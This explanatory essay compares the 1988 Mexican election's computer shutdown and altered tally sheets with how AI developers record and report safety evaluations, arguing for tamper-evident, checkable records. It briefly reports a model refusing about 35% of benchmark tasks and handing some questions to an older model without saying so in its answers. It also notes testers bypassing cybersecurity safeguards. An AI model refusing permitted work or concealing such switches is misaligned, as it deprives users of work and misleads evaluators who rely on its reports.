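# Mexico's 1988 Vote-Count Shutdown and Tamper-Evident Records of AI Safety Evaluations

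## Who counts and who checks: vote tallies and AI safety evaluations

Mexico elected a president on 6 July 1988. That night the government's system for collecting and adding up results from across the country stopped showing figures. The authorities later declared the ruling party's candidate the winner, and people still dispute the count. The government had run the election, kept the official papers and announced the result.

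Companies that develop AI models are in a position that looks similar in some ways. Before releasing a model, they run safety evaluations, which test whether it has dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a weapon, or behaves in harmful ways. The developer usually runs these tests, keeps the records and reports the results. How similar the two cases are is open to argument. Neither a blank screen during a vote count nor a company's evaluation of its own model is proof of dishonesty.

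The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) had held the presidency since 1929, under this and earlier names. Its candidate in 1988 was Carlos Salinas de Gortari, a Harvard-trained budget minister. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former president's son who had broken with the PRI, ran for a left-wing coalition, the National Democratic Front (FDN). Manuel Clouthier, a northern businessman, ran for the conservative National Action Party (PAN).

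### From ballot to national result

When voting ends in a Mexican election, poll workers at each polling station count the ballots and write each candidate's total on a tally sheet (*acta*). Any party representatives present sign the sheet and take a copy. The sheet then goes to a district council, of which Mexico had 300 in 1988. For the 2015 election, the federal electoral tribunal (TEPJF) defined the district count as the sum of the results on the district's tally sheets, including the results of any recount. Adding the tally sheets into district totals, and those totals into a national result, is called tabulation. In 1988 the districts also phoned early figures to the Interior Ministry in Mexico City, which was faster than the official count and separate from it.

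An invented district with three polling stations and three candidates shows where things can go wrong.

| Polling station | Ballots in the box | Ana | Bruno | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 120 | 150 | 30 |
| 2 | 250 | 90 | 140 | 20 |
| 3 | 300 | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| District total | 850 | 370 | 390 | 90 |

Bruno wins by 20 votes. Suppose a poll worker at station 1 writes 105 for Bruno instead of 150. Bruno falls to 345 and Ana wins, although nobody has cheated. The parties' copies carry the same mistake, so comparing them with the original would not reveal it. The only sign of the error is that the candidates' votes on the sheet add up to 255, while the box held 300 ballots. In data from five Mexican national elections, more than 40% of polling stations had inconsistencies in their tallies, and the errors did not appear to favour any party.

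Suppose instead that the sheet from station 2 is correct when it leaves the polling station, but an official at the district council writes a 1 in front of Ana's 90, raising her total to 470 votes. This is aggregation fraud, which means changing vote totals after the polling-station count, while officials are adding them up. The change can again be detected by arithmetic, since the sheet now shows 350 votes from 250 ballots. But a more careful forger would also take 100 votes from Bruno to balance the sum. Then only a recount of the ballots, or the copy held by Bruno's party, would reveal the change.

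Or the sheet from station 2 might never arrive. Ana would then lead by 280 to 250, even though every remaining number is true. Anyone with a list of the district's polling stations would notice the missing sheet at once, but it can't be detected from the district total alone.

### From test task to system card

An AI evaluation also turns many small observations into one figure. The developer gives the model a set of tasks, often several times each, because the model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. For each attempt, software saves a transcript of the text the model received, what it wrote and what it did. A person, a program or another AI model scores the transcript. The developer averages the scores and reports the average in the model's system card, a document of evaluation results usually published at release.

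Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model that differ in their safeguards, describes a test of whether the model could turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. The test included five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash, for a total of 250. Each attempt scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control or 1 for a complete attack. Mythos 5 scored 1 on 221 attempts, which Anthropic reported as 88.4%.

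A smaller, invented test makes the weak points easier to see. A developer gives a model five attempts at each of ten hacking tasks, and has promised extra safeguards if the success rate reaches 25%. The model solves one task five times, another four times, a third three times, and three more once each. It never solves the other four. In total, it succeeds in 15 of 50 attempts.

| What happens on the way to the system card | Calculation | Published figure |
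|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 15 of 50 | 30% |
| The grader marks three successes as failures | 12 of 50 | 24% |
| The developer drops the task that the model solved five times | 10 of 45 | 22% |
| The developer repeats the test under other settings and prints only the lowest result | 10 of 50 | 20% |
| Someone types the number of successes where the percentage belongs | none | 15% |
| The developer counts tasks solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 60% |

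Four of the six figures fall below the promised threshold. The 60% and 30% figures come from the same transcripts, and both are correct. They measure different things, so a reader needs to know which one the developer measured.

Published system cards sometimes contain errors. In September, Anthropic (2025) corrected the numbers for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks in its May system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The right numbers had appeared four weeks earlier in an addendum for a later model. Anthropic (2026) removed a quotation from the Claude Mythos Preview card one day after the card's date because the words had come from a different model. Nothing suggests that either error was deliberate, and Anthropic reported both itself.

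A checker needs the evaluation record to trace a figure back through these steps. The record consists of the model version, the test version, the settings, the transcripts, the scores and a list of every run. A system card usually gives the final figure and a description of the steps that led to it.

### Who controls each step

In 1988 the PRI largely controlled the vote count in an election in which it was competing. Campuzano Montoya's *Las elecciones de 1988* describes electoral rules under which the Interior Secretary appointed and controlled all the officials in charge of the election. The PRI also had a majority on the Federal Electoral Commission, so the opposition parties could not block a decision there even if they all voted together.

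A developer that tests its own model has more control, because it also picks or writes the tasks, decides which version of the model to test, chooses the settings, runs the attempts, arranges the grading and selects what to publish. The Mythos 5 card discloses much of this. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. In some conversation tests, its own experts write instructions for an imaginary user, another Claude model plays that user, and a grader scores the exchange against a rubric for the type of risk. Much of the testing for chemical and biological danger used an earlier version of the model without the training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expected that version to be about as capable as the final one in the ways that matter, but did not compare the two directly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision about what the findings mean for the company's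 risk assessment.

The company has money at stake in that determination, because a bad result can delay a release or require costly safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this a structural conflict of interest and describes pressure on safety teams to narrow what they examine or to approve a model early so that it can ship on time. It also points to groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep their doubts quiet.

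This can bias a result towards release even when everyone is honest and every correction is right. Suppose the team in the invented test gets 30%, which is over the line, so people look hard for mistakes. They find that the answer to the task the model solved five times had been left in a file by accident. They rightly drop the task, and the figure falls to 22%. If the first figure had been 22%, far fewer people would have looked for the opposite fault, such as a task that no model could have solved because a server was down.

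However, a developer that releases a dangerous model may suffer for it later, and developers do publish unflattering findings. Anthropic reported that its model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also reported that testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within a few hours. These disclosures are decent evidence against treating system cards as advertising. They are weaker evidence that the cards are complete, since readers cannot tell from the bad news in a card how much other bad news there was.

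### Four questions about a record

Arguments about elections and about AI results tend to run several complaints together. It helps to ask separately:

1. Was the entry true when someone made it?
2. Did anyone change it later?
3. Is the record complete?
4. Can an outsider check?

A record can do well on one of these and badly on another. The 105 written for Bruno at station 1 was false from the start, and locking the sheet in a safe would only have preserved the error. Whether an entry is true when written also depends on what came before. If somebody stuffs a ballot box, the poll workers may produce an accurate count of false votes. A grading error or a vague baseline does similar damage in an AI evaluation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous abilities, notes that developers may describe a model as above the human average without making clear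 how expert the humans were. Good record-keeping also cannot settle whether the test measures the danger at all.

Later changes are easier to catch if someone else holds evidence of how the record used to look. In a Mexican polling station, that evidence is the party's copy. For computer files, it can be a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if the file changes. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Anyone who recorded the hash of a set of transcripts on Monday can compute it again on Friday, and if the two hashes differ, the transcripts have changed.

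Unlike a carbon copy, a hash doesn't show what a file contained before it was changed. It is also of little use if only the file's owner keeps it, because an owner who changes the file can compute a new hash. Tamper-evident logs address this weakness by joining many hashes into a tree and leaving fingerprints with outside witnesses.

Not every later change is suspicious. OpenAI (2026) updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, after publishing the system card for GPT-6 Astra, then added a note to the card and put the new results in an appendix. Anthropic changed its description of one kind of risk in the summary of its Mythos 5 card from "low" to "very low" to match the body, and listed the change at the front. These disclosures are useful, but the developers write them, and a reader who kept no earlier copy has to trust that they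 are complete.

Completeness means that a record contains every polling station or every run, including the unfavourable ones. Election authorities fix the list of polling stations before anyone votes, so a missing tally sheet leaves a visible gap. An AI developer, however, can run a test once or forty times, and unless it publicly committed to a plan beforehand, only its own staff know how many results there should be. Such commitments are hard to find. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered published results on 635 AI tests, checked for links to plans registered in advance, and found none.

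Outsiders can check an evaluation by reading the original record or repeating the work. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. In the 180 cases where a developer and an outsider had both published results for the same model on the same test, outsiders reported 16.6% of those settings on average and developers reported none. Most of this material concerns general ability rather than safety. Public safety tests did better in one respect, since developers were the only source for just 0.8% of the results. Outsiders can run these tests because the tasks are public, but they cannot run private ones. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, concluded that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results in the card. Some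 depended on internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic did not offer to the public. The analysis also found similar practices across the industry.

An outside evaluator with a good test may still struggle to confirm which model it is testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists this among the main difficulties in checking another party's evaluation, along with keeping the process secure for both sides. Independent testers of Claude Fable 5 met both problems in 2026. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators running Agents' Last Exam reported that the model refused about 35% of the tasks. It also misclassified some science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The switch appeared in a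 separate log entry but not in the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning problems, declined to run its verified test because Anthropic's data retention rules would have required handing over the questions.

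## How Mexico's tabulation system stopped on 6 July 1988

Manuel Bartlett headed the Interior Ministry in 1988, and so controlled the election officials. He also chaired the Federal Electoral Commission, and had lost the PRI's nomination to Salinas the year before. Opposition parties in Congress had jointly rejected the new electoral code in December 1986, and the interior minister's control was one of their complaints, as Loaeza recounts in *La crisis electoral del 6 de julio de 1988*.

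The code did not require the ministry to show anyone early results. Bartlett agreed only a few days before the vote to let the parties follow the figures on computer terminals as they came in, which no Mexican election had allowed before. Molinar and Weldon recall in *Elecciones de 1988 en México* (2014, first published in 1990) that the authorities had also promised official figures on election night.

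### The computer in the basement

The most detailed account of the system comes from José Newman, who headed the National Electoral Registry, the office that kept the voter roll. Twenty years after the election, he began telling his story to a journalist who had covered the Commission's sessions in 1988. *Vivir en el sistema* (Anaya García de Alba, 2011) presents that account as one man's testimony. Newman had good reason to put the blame elsewhere. Six days after the vote, Clouthier filed a criminal complaint against him, mainly over the voter roll but also over the computer failure. Prosecutors dropped the case at the end of August.

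In Newman's account, the ministry's basement held a central computer, 220 direct telephone lines and another 60 support telephones. District officials were to phone in the results from 54,641 polling stations. Operators wrote these down and passed the sheets to typists, who entered the figures into the computer. The parties' terminals were in a different building, the registry's offices on Insurgentes Sur. Officials would not tell the parties where the central computer was, citing security.

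Óscar de Lassé, an adviser to Bartlett and former head of the ministry's political intelligence office, ran the operation. According to Newman, de Lassé was to choose which results went to the party terminals, to "regulate the trend". The technicians at the terminals had codes that opened only a separate file of selected results, and electronic locks kept them out of the full file. The party representatives did not know that there were two files.

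A filter like this can mislead even when every number shown is correct. Suppose the basement computer holds results from ten polling stations with 200 votes each. Ana has won seven of them by 110 to 90, and Bruno has won the other three by the same margin, so Ana leads by 1,040 to 960. An official sends the terminals the results from Bruno's three stations and one of Ana's. The terminals show Bruno ahead by 420 to 380. A party that checked those four results against its own copies of the tally sheets would find them all correct.

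### The evening of 6 July

Newman had told the press that a "reliable trend" would be available on election night, and the newspaper *Excélsior* printed the promise on its front page that morning. De Lassé read it and thought the promise was impossible to keep.

By early afternoon, PRI governors were hearing bad news from the polling stations, where many of the party's representatives had not turned up. Bartlett called President Miguel de la Madrid to warn him. Before the Commission resumed its session that evening, he called again to say that a great many votes were coming in for Cárdenas.

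At about 6:30 p.m. Newman, sitting beside Bartlett at the Commission, took a call from his deputy at the registry. The party representatives were asking for the results, and she was handing out coffee and biscuits to keep them calm. A second colleague, Elías Ruiz, then told him he was worried that de Lassé's operators might let out information that nobody could then control. Election officials expected the first results to come from the cities, where the PRI was weak. Releasing those results would make the PRI appear to be losing, but withholding them would make the parties suspect fraud.

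Between 7:30 and 7:45 p.m., the PAN's terminal showed that the PRI had lost at three polling stations in Hidalgo, a state north of the capital. The other terminals stayed dark, and a technician blamed the modem. Shortly after 8 p.m. they all came on and showed the PRI losing at about seven Hidalgo stations, roughly one in every 7,800 of the country's polling stations. Somebody called out that there were figures from Morelos too, and then all the screens went off.

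The representatives demanded the access codes, moved the technicians aside and tried the keyboards themselves. Ruiz told Newman he dreaded what would happen if the national figures appeared. When the representatives set off for the ministry to protest, Bartlett sent Newman to find out what was happening. Newman found de Lassé smoking a cigar with his feet on the desk. One of de Lassé's monitors was showing the Commission's session and the other a western.

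At about 9 p.m. the PAN's Diego Fernández de Cevallos told the Commission that the computer had gone quiet. He was punning on *se calló* ("it fell silent") and *se cayó* ("it fell" or "it crashed"), which sound the same in Mexican Spanish, and he said he was glad the verb was the one for silence. The Commission's technical secretary, Fernando Elías Calles, replied that the system had in fact crashed. Bartlett called a recess. Mexicans still call the episode *la caída del sistema* ("the fall of the system").

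Half an hour later, in Bartlett's office, de Lassé said that the ministry's head of computing, Rubén Guerra, had come upstairs and told him people were getting into the system. De Lassé said Guerra had switched the system off because he didn't know what to do, and that he had told Guerra to turn it back on. De Lassé also had results from about 300 polling stations, and they looked bad for the PRI. Bartlett then told Newman to tell the parties that there were many telephone lines, that the rain was causing short circuits and that a transformer had failed. Newman refused, so Elías Calles went instead.

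By now Cárdenas, Clouthier and Rosario Ibarra, the candidate of a small left-wing party, had reached the ministry. The Texas Observer (1988) reported that guards turned them away at first, and that the three then went in with a crowd of journalists. In a joint statement, they warned that they would not recognize the results unless the authorities restored the legality of the process. Bartlett noticed that the statement was typed and suspected that they had prepared it before the screens failed. He may have been right, since its complaints were about absent election officials, inflated voter rolls and people voting more than once, none of which depended on the computer.

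The number of polling stations with results in the basement computer kept rising, to about 900 by a quarter past eleven. Elías Calles took the party representatives down to see it and told them it was a reserve machine the ministry had started because the other one had failed. Newman, who had come along, wondered which other machine he meant. The representatives asked the engineer on duty, Luis Urbina, how many stations he had. Urbina took out a slip of paper and read off 1,025, and they demanded the results at once. Urbina saw from Elías Calles's face that he had made a mistake. He turned to leave and walked into a glass partition, which broke and cut his nose, and the visit ended without the representatives getting the results.

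At midnight de la Madrid asked Bartlett whether he could declare Salinas the winner, and Bartlett said he had too little information. According to his memoir, the president reasoned that if the PRI had lost, it would have bigger problems than a premature announcement. Soon after 1:30 a.m. the PRI's leader, Jorge de la Vega, proclaimed Salinas's victory on national television. At that point the ministry had results from perhaps 2% of polling stations and had published none of them.

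Juan Molinar, a political scientist at Mexico's national university, was waiting in the Commission's chamber and watched the announcement on a monitor. His *Crónica del día en que el Sistema se Cayó-Calló* (Molinar Horcasitas, 1988) describes what followed. Bartlett reopened the session by accusing the opposition candidates of incivility. Their representatives replied that it was uncivil to celebrate a victory when the Commission had no figures. The first package of results arrived several hours later, at 5 a.m. It covered 1,000 polling stations and gave Salinas 42%, Cárdenas 39% and Clouthier 17%. It came too late for the morning newspapers, which carried the PRI's celebration instead.

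### What stopped and what carried on

The basement computer kept adding to its early tally that night, so it is not quite right to say, as people often do, that the government stopped counting votes. The tally grew from about 300 stations to more than 1,000 within a few hours. Poll workers had counted the ballots, or were still counting them, at the polling stations, and the district councils' official count was not due until 10 July. Cantú's *The Fingerprints of Fraud* likewise describes a computer that kept receiving results after the screens went blank, and district councils that kept receiving tally sheets.

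When the government stopped publishing results and turned off the terminals, it did not change anyone's vote, but for the rest of the night the ministry could watch results come in that the opposition could not see. In an interview that Cantú quotes, De Lassé, a ministry official, later admitted that the suspension of the public count was deliberate. He said that the ministry had announced whatever totals the districts sent it, and that if anybody amended the results, it happened in the districts. This claim cleared his own ministry, but it may be true, given the altered tally sheets that researchers later found.

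### Where the accounts conflict

Newman, Molinar and Cárdenas all place the trouble in Hidalgo and agree that the PRI was doing badly, but they differ on much else. Cárdenas gave his version in a speech at a law conference in March 2004, published as *6 de julio de 1988*.

| | Newman, in Anaya García de Alba | Molinar Horcasitas | Cárdenas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the display failed | Soon after 8 p.m.; the Commission heard at about 9 | Soon after the first polls closed, which was at 6 p.m. | On the afternoon or evening of election day |
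| What had come out | Three, then about seven Hidalgo polling stations | One station in Tula, Hidalgo, which officials then called a test | Figures for the Tula district that contradicted a signed tally sheet |
| Where the results went | The ministry's basement | The registry's eighth floor, then a computer centre at Lecumberri; the basement was a late replacement | The Commission's computer centre |
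| Who stopped it | A technician, by de Lassé's account | No one named | The president |

The disagreement over the time may be as much as two or three hours. Newman gives clock times for a series of telephone calls, but he was recalling them two decades later. Molinar published his chronicle within about three months and gives few exact times. They also disagree about when Newman left the chamber. Molinar writes that he slipped out after Fernández de Cevallos made his pun, but Newman says Bartlett had already sent him out and that he watched the scene on de Lassé's monitor. Cantú puts the blank screens in the ministry rather than the registry, and The Texas Observer seems to place the crash in the week after the vote.

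The two stories about where the data went are easier to reconcile. Molinar was repeating what officials had told the parties, and he put "supposedly" in front of nearly every step. In the official version, staff on the eighth floor of the registry took the calls, couriers or clerks got the figures to Lecumberri, and a modem sent them back to terminals on the third floor of the registry. Guards stopped the representatives from going up to the eighth floor. When some of them did see the basement, Molinar was struck by how well equipped the supposedly improvised centre was. It had hundreds of direct lines to the districts, which a ministry could hardly have installed in an evening. The simplest explanation for those lines, and for Newman's puzzlement about the "other" computer, is that the basement had been the real centre all along.

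Newman's story also does not explain why the first results on the screens showed the PRI losing, if de Lassé was picking results to make it look good. An operator may have sent the wrong file, as Ruiz had feared, or the officials may have been testing the connection, as they told the parties. The filter may also have been a plan that nobody had yet put into practice. Newman is the only source for it. Cantú does not independently support Newman's account of the ministry's inner workings, because he interviewed Newman too.

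### Why the screens went dark

The government blamed overloaded telephone lines. Fernández de Cevallos told reporters that night that officials had described a "saturation" of lines which had blocked the computer centre. A shortage of lines could easily have slowed the results. With 280 telephones for 54,641 polling stations, each telephone had to take about 195 results, which at two minutes each would have meant six and a half hours of dictation without a break. It was also raining. But busy telephones in the basement would only have kept new figures from arriving, and would not have wiped the old ones off screens in another building.

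A broken modem or a power cut might have made the screens fail. However, if Newman is right, Bartlett put together the story of the rain and the transformer after de Lassé had told him that somebody had switched the system off. The ministry had an obvious interest in blaming an accident. De Lassé's later admission makes it very hard to believe the failure was one.

The story of the panicking technician is hearsay. An operator said something to Guerra, Guerra told de Lassé, and de Lassé told Bartlett in front of Newman, who told a journalist twenty years later. The story also helped de Lassé, whom Bartlett was blaming to his face. And it seems to conflict with Ruiz's account. Guerra supposedly switched off the system because people were getting into it, but Ruiz told Newman over the telephone that the screens went off before the party representatives reached for the keyboards. Someone may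 have tried to get in earlier without Ruiz noticing. Even so, the technician's fear only makes sense if the computer held results that the parties were not meant to see.

Others have blamed President de la Madrid. Cantú cites his 2004 memoir, *Cambio de rumbo*, for the statement that the early results alarmed him and that he instructed officials to interrupt the public count a few minutes before the screens went blank. Cárdenas called the book a confession. But the sentence he quotes from it says only that "that information stopped being given" because the district officials were now busy working out the official result, and doesn't mention an order.

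The New York Times had covered the memoir earlier that month in *Ex-President in Mexico Casts New Light on Rigged 1988 Election* (Thompson, 2004). The article quotes de la Madrid recalling the first results from around the capital: "I felt like a bucket of ice water had fallen on me." Bartlett had warned him that the returns were running heavily against the PRI. The public was demanding figures, and in Thompson's summary, the government lied and said the computer had crashed. She also observes that de la Madrid chose his words carefully and cast himself as a supporting actor who followed his staff's advice.

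The president telephoned Bartlett after 10:30 p.m., apparently to ask what was happening, and Newman heard Bartlett tell him that there had been a technical interruption. That would be a strange thing to tell the man who had ordered the interruption, but Newman could hear only Bartlett's side of the call, and Bartlett's subordinates were present. The memoir is good evidence that de la Madrid knew the results were bad and went along with hiding them, but weaker evidence that he personally had the terminals turned off at eight o'clock.

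The sources also disagree about who decided to claim victory. According to Anaya García de Alba, de la Vega told President de la Madrid that he would make the announcement unless the president objected, and de la Madrid told him to do his duty. Thompson reports that de la Madrid made the decision himself, on de la Vega's advice, to claim victory before the opposition candidates could. Cárdenas says the president ordered the announcement. In all three accounts, the president approved an announcement that was not based on an official count.

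Arturo Núñez, the director of Mexico's new electoral institute, gave a more forgiving explanation in August 1994. He told foreign reporters that the first returns in 1988 had come from Mexico City and the surrounding state and did not represent the country. "Obviously, they opted to crash the system," he said, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computers Will Watch, Tally Mexican Vote*. Núñez was days away from running a presidential election and wanted reporters to understand why early and late figures might differ. His use of "obviously" suggests that he was guessing at the motive.

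But he was probably right about the returns, and some of the best evidence comes from Cárdenas's coalition, which collected results from its own representatives. On 7 July it had results for about 14% of the national vote, with Cárdenas on 40.2% and the PRI on 26.8%. Two days later it had results for 35% of the vote, and the gap had narrowed to 38.8% against 32.7%. The PRI did not control these figures, yet its share rose by six points as more places reported. Some of the rise could come from fraud at the polling stations, but it is what one would expect if the cities reported first.

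This would explain why an official might dread publishing the early figures, but it does not justify hiding them. The ministry could have published them with a warning, or broken them down by state so that readers could see which areas were missing. The explanation also doesn't match de la Madrid's recollection that he feared the results might be similar across the country.

These explanations are mostly compatible. Guerra could have panicked and switched off a system that his superiors had built to hold back bad news, and the president could have been content to leave it off. It seems fairly safe to conclude that somebody at the ministry stopped the display on purpose and that the government then lied about the reason. It remains unclear who gave the order, or whether anyone needed to give one. Bartlett has since given his own account in interviews, but the Univision column *A Fraud Foretold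 in Mexico* dismissed it as confusing and fanciful.

### What the opposition could check

The parties could not settle any of this at the time. To tell whether the shutdown was a fault or had been ordered, they would have needed a record of which results had reached the basement, when they had arrived, and who had cut off the terminals. Only the ministry could have kept one. It owned the computer, decided what the screens showed, and was the only source of an explanation when they went dark. The representatives could confront a technician, but he too worked for the ministry and may not have known the answer.

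Around midnight, Urbina said the computer held results from 1,025 polling stations. Newman was sure that they favoured Cárdenas because they were among the first to arrive, although he does not claim to have seen the totals. At 5 a.m. the ministry published results from 1,000 stations, with Salinas three points ahead. Either these were the same stations and Newman was wrong, or somebody had chosen different ones.

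Molinar suspected that officials had chosen which results to release. Hours earlier, one opposition representative had seen a printout of results from 1,000 polling stations, which officials said they could not hand over because nobody had added them up. Molinar doubted that such a large computer needed half the night to do this. Another representative had seen results from three stations in Yucatán where the PRI had won every vote. After officials released the package of results, the parties began checking it in a building next door. They could compare each station's result with their own copy of the tally sheet, if they had one. But the comparison could not show whether these were the first 1,000 results to arrive or 1,000 that an official had picked.

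A fast count of its own would have helped Cárdenas's coalition. According to Cárdenas, his adviser Francisco Xavier Ovando had designed a network to gather results from all 300 districts on election day. Gunmen killed Ovando and his assistant in Mexico City four days before the vote. The coalition still collected figures, but on 7 July it had only a seventh of the national vote, from the places its people had been able to cover. Its sample put Cárdenas 13 points ahead, while the ministry's put Salinas three points ahead. Neither side could show that the polling stations in its sample were typical.

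The district councils held the official count on 10 July. The published figures, which left out spoiled ballots, gave Salinas 50.7%, Cárdenas 31.1% and Clouthier 16.8%. Salinas had gained almost nine points since the 5 a.m. release, and Cárdenas had lost eight. Late results from the countryside could have caused this shift, as could officials changing the totals in the district offices. The only way to find out was to check the tally sheets and the ballots.

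## What the 1988 tally sheets could and could not prove

The official result was based on the paper tally sheets, not on the ministry's computer. Mexico's National Archive still has the sheets, which are the fullest surviving record of the vote, but somebody appears to have changed the numbers on many of them.

### From the polling station to the district council

Poll workers gave party representatives their carbon copies and posted the results outside the polling station. The head of the station then had 12 hours in a city, or 36 in the countryside, to deliver the results to the district council, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PRI Confident as Mexico Votes; Fraud Charged*. A party with no representative at the station got no copy and had no later chance to get one it could trust.

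The 1987 electoral code strengthened safeguards at polling stations but weakened them at district councils. It gave party representatives legal standing for the first time and made expelling one from a polling station grounds for annulling the votes there. But it also allowed district councils to amend the results of any polling station, and it guaranteed the PRI a majority on every council. Cantú puts that majority at 19 votes to 12. Molinar and Weldon give almost the same figure, 19 of 32, for the Federal Electoral Commission, so Cantú may have the wrong body. Either way, he describes councils where the opposition could object to an amendment but not block it.

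The government's account of the vote count is in the Cámara de Diputados' *Dictamen de calificación de la elección presidencial de Carlos Salinas de Gortari* (1988), the ruling in which the lower house of Congress certified the election that September. The PRI held 260 of the chamber's 500 seats. Each council was supposed to compare its own sheets with the parties' copies. The deputies wrote that where the two plainly disagreed, the ballot packets had been opened at the parties' request. They concluded that the district totals had full legal force because the parties had been able to inspect the ballots and challenge the results in court.

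### How the numbers changed

Opposition witnesses remembered the district counts differently. Cantú quotes Preston and Dillon's description of the count in Puebla's second district, where an official read out each sheet and a secretary copied the numbers onto a spreadsheet. The PAN's representative complained that the secretary was adding a zero to Salinas's votes, turning 73 into 730. All the opposition parties demanded a check, but the PRI majority voted them down. Two representatives of a left-wing party confirmed the story to Cantú and said they had later found a gap of more than 70,000 between the district's presidential and congressional votes. That figure looks wrong, since the district's official presidential total was only about 58,000. They may have been thinking of another district.

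A secretary who pads a spreadsheet leaves evidence, because the tally sheet still shows 73, so changing the tally sheet itself is safer. A member of the Popular Socialist Party, which belonged to Cárdenas's coalition, gave Congress a list of such changes from one district. He said the head of the district committee had produced altered sheets at the count on 10 July.

| Polling station | Votes for | On the parties' copy | On the sheet at the district count |
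|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | PRI | 232 | 1,422 |
| 3 | PRI | 184 | 2,488 |
| 4 | PRI | 154 | 720 |
| 4 | Popular Socialist Party | 240 | 140 |

Mexico had about 38 million registered voters in 1988, or roughly 700 per polling station, so it would have been remarkable for one party to genuinely receive 2,488 votes at a single station.

The sheets in the archive contain similar changes. Poll workers wrote each candidate's total in both numerals and words, which made forgery harder. On one sheet from Puebla, Salinas's total is written in words as 166. Somebody changed the numerals to 1,866 by turning the 1 into an 8 and adding another 1 in front, then squeezed in the word *mil* ("thousand") in different handwriting and in the wrong place. On a sheet from Veracruz, somebody changed 32 votes to 582 by closing the loops of the 3 and adding a 5. Another Puebla sheet originally gave Salinas 65 votes and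 Clouthier 8. In a different ink, Salinas has 900, Clouthier has 2, and the numbers for the other candidates run 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

Newman, the former head of the voter registry, told Cantú that changing the sheets was common practice at the time. He said poll workers would press lightly with their pens so that the figures could be altered later. If he was right, some of the people who filled in the sheets were complicit.

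A party that had kept its copy of a tally sheet could complain to an electoral tribunal, but the tribunal depended on the district committees for the originals. In Guerrero's eighth district, every party on the ballot except the PRI joined a complaint against the committee. The tribunal rejected it because the committee had not sent the tally sheets. The Cámara de Diputados then looked at the papers and decided they did not prove the parties' case.

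The tribunal upheld 23 complaints, in whole or in part, and rejected another 138 as unfounded. Its rulings annulled 58,330 presidential votes, including 28,281 for Salinas and 17,024 for Cárdenas, which cut Salinas's lead of more than 3.6 million votes by about 11,000. The deputies also restored 31 votes to the PAN at one polling station in Jalisco, after the documents showed that somebody had deducted them. The system could therefore correct a number when the right documents reached the officials who could change it.

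### District totals and burned ballots

Checking the sheets against the official result was also difficult because the authorities published the final figures only by district. Anyone with carbon copies from 150 of a district's 180 polling stations could subtract their sum from the district total, but the remainder would be a combined figure for the other 30 stations.

Cárdenas tried a national version of this subtraction in his 2004 speech. He quoted de la Madrid as admitting in his memoir that results for about 30,000 polling stations were available individually, while those for another 25,000 appeared only within district totals. Cárdenas led Salinas 39.4% to 35.8% in the first group, but Salinas had 67.6% in the second. Cárdenas added that Clouthier's share was about 21.4% in both groups, and concluded that the PRI had stolen votes only from his own coalition.

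He seems to have swapped two numbers. Official totals gave Cárdenas 5,956,988 votes and Clouthier 3,267,159. Subtracting their votes in the first group leaves about 1.88 million for Cárdenas and 1.05 million for Clouthier out of 8.79 million in the second group, or 21.4% and 12.0%. Both men's shares fell by nearly half from the first group to the second. Adding votes for Salinas would have lowered both shares like this, but so would a large rural vote for the PRI, since the parties were most likely to have results from places where they had people.

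His figures for single districts are harder to explain innocently. In Puebla's fourth district, he said, Salinas received 109.8% of the votes from the stations without individual results, and in the eighth district he received 103.2%. A share above 100% is possible only if other candidates received a negative number of votes. In the fourth district, the total gave Clouthier 1,152 fewer votes, and Cárdenas 3,589 fewer, than they already had from the stations with known results. Either the station results were wrong or somebody had taken votes away.

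The ballots might have settled such cases. After the count, the packets went to the Chamber of Deputies for safekeeping. According to Cárdenas, PRI and PAN deputies later agreed to burn them, and Cantú dates the destruction to 1992. The PAN had lost in 1988 but had since begun working with the new government. Salinas lacked the two-thirds majority he needed to amend the constitution, and Molinar and Weldon recount that the PAN supplied the missing votes twice in his first year.

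### Reading 53,249 sheets

With the ballots gone, the remaining test was to examine the tally sheets. For his 2019 study, Cantú, a political scientist at the University of Houston, and two assistants photographed every 1988 sheet they could find in the National Archive, and a team of typists entered the votes. A handful were too faded to read, which left 53,249 sheets from nearly all of the country's polling stations.

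No one could inspect so many images carefully and consistently, so Cantú trained a computer program to do it. He first labelled 1,050 images by hand, half of them "with alterations" and half "without". For the altered half, he picked out sheets with blatant changes from districts where witnesses had reported fraud, then added similar examples from elsewhere. The other half included sheets with innocent corrections, such as a number a poll worker had entered on the wrong line, so that the program would not flag every crossing-out as fraud. It also included some unaltered sheets on which one candidate had every vote, so that the program would classify sheets by the handwriting rather than the result.

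The program was a convolutional neural network, a common tool for recognizing images. It slides small filters across a picture of a tally sheet to detect edges and curves, combines these into more complex shapes, and estimates the probability that the sheet was altered. Training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its estimates and the human labels. Cantú had it flag a sheet only if the estimated probability of alteration was at least twice that of no alteration.

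To measure the program's accuracy, Cantú trained it on 900 of the labelled images, tested it on the other 150, and repeated this 20 times with different random splits. On average it missed 15% of the altered sheets and wrongly flagged 7% of the unaltered ones. He also asked 200 online workers and four students to label samples of the images without seeing his labels, and they largely agreed with him.

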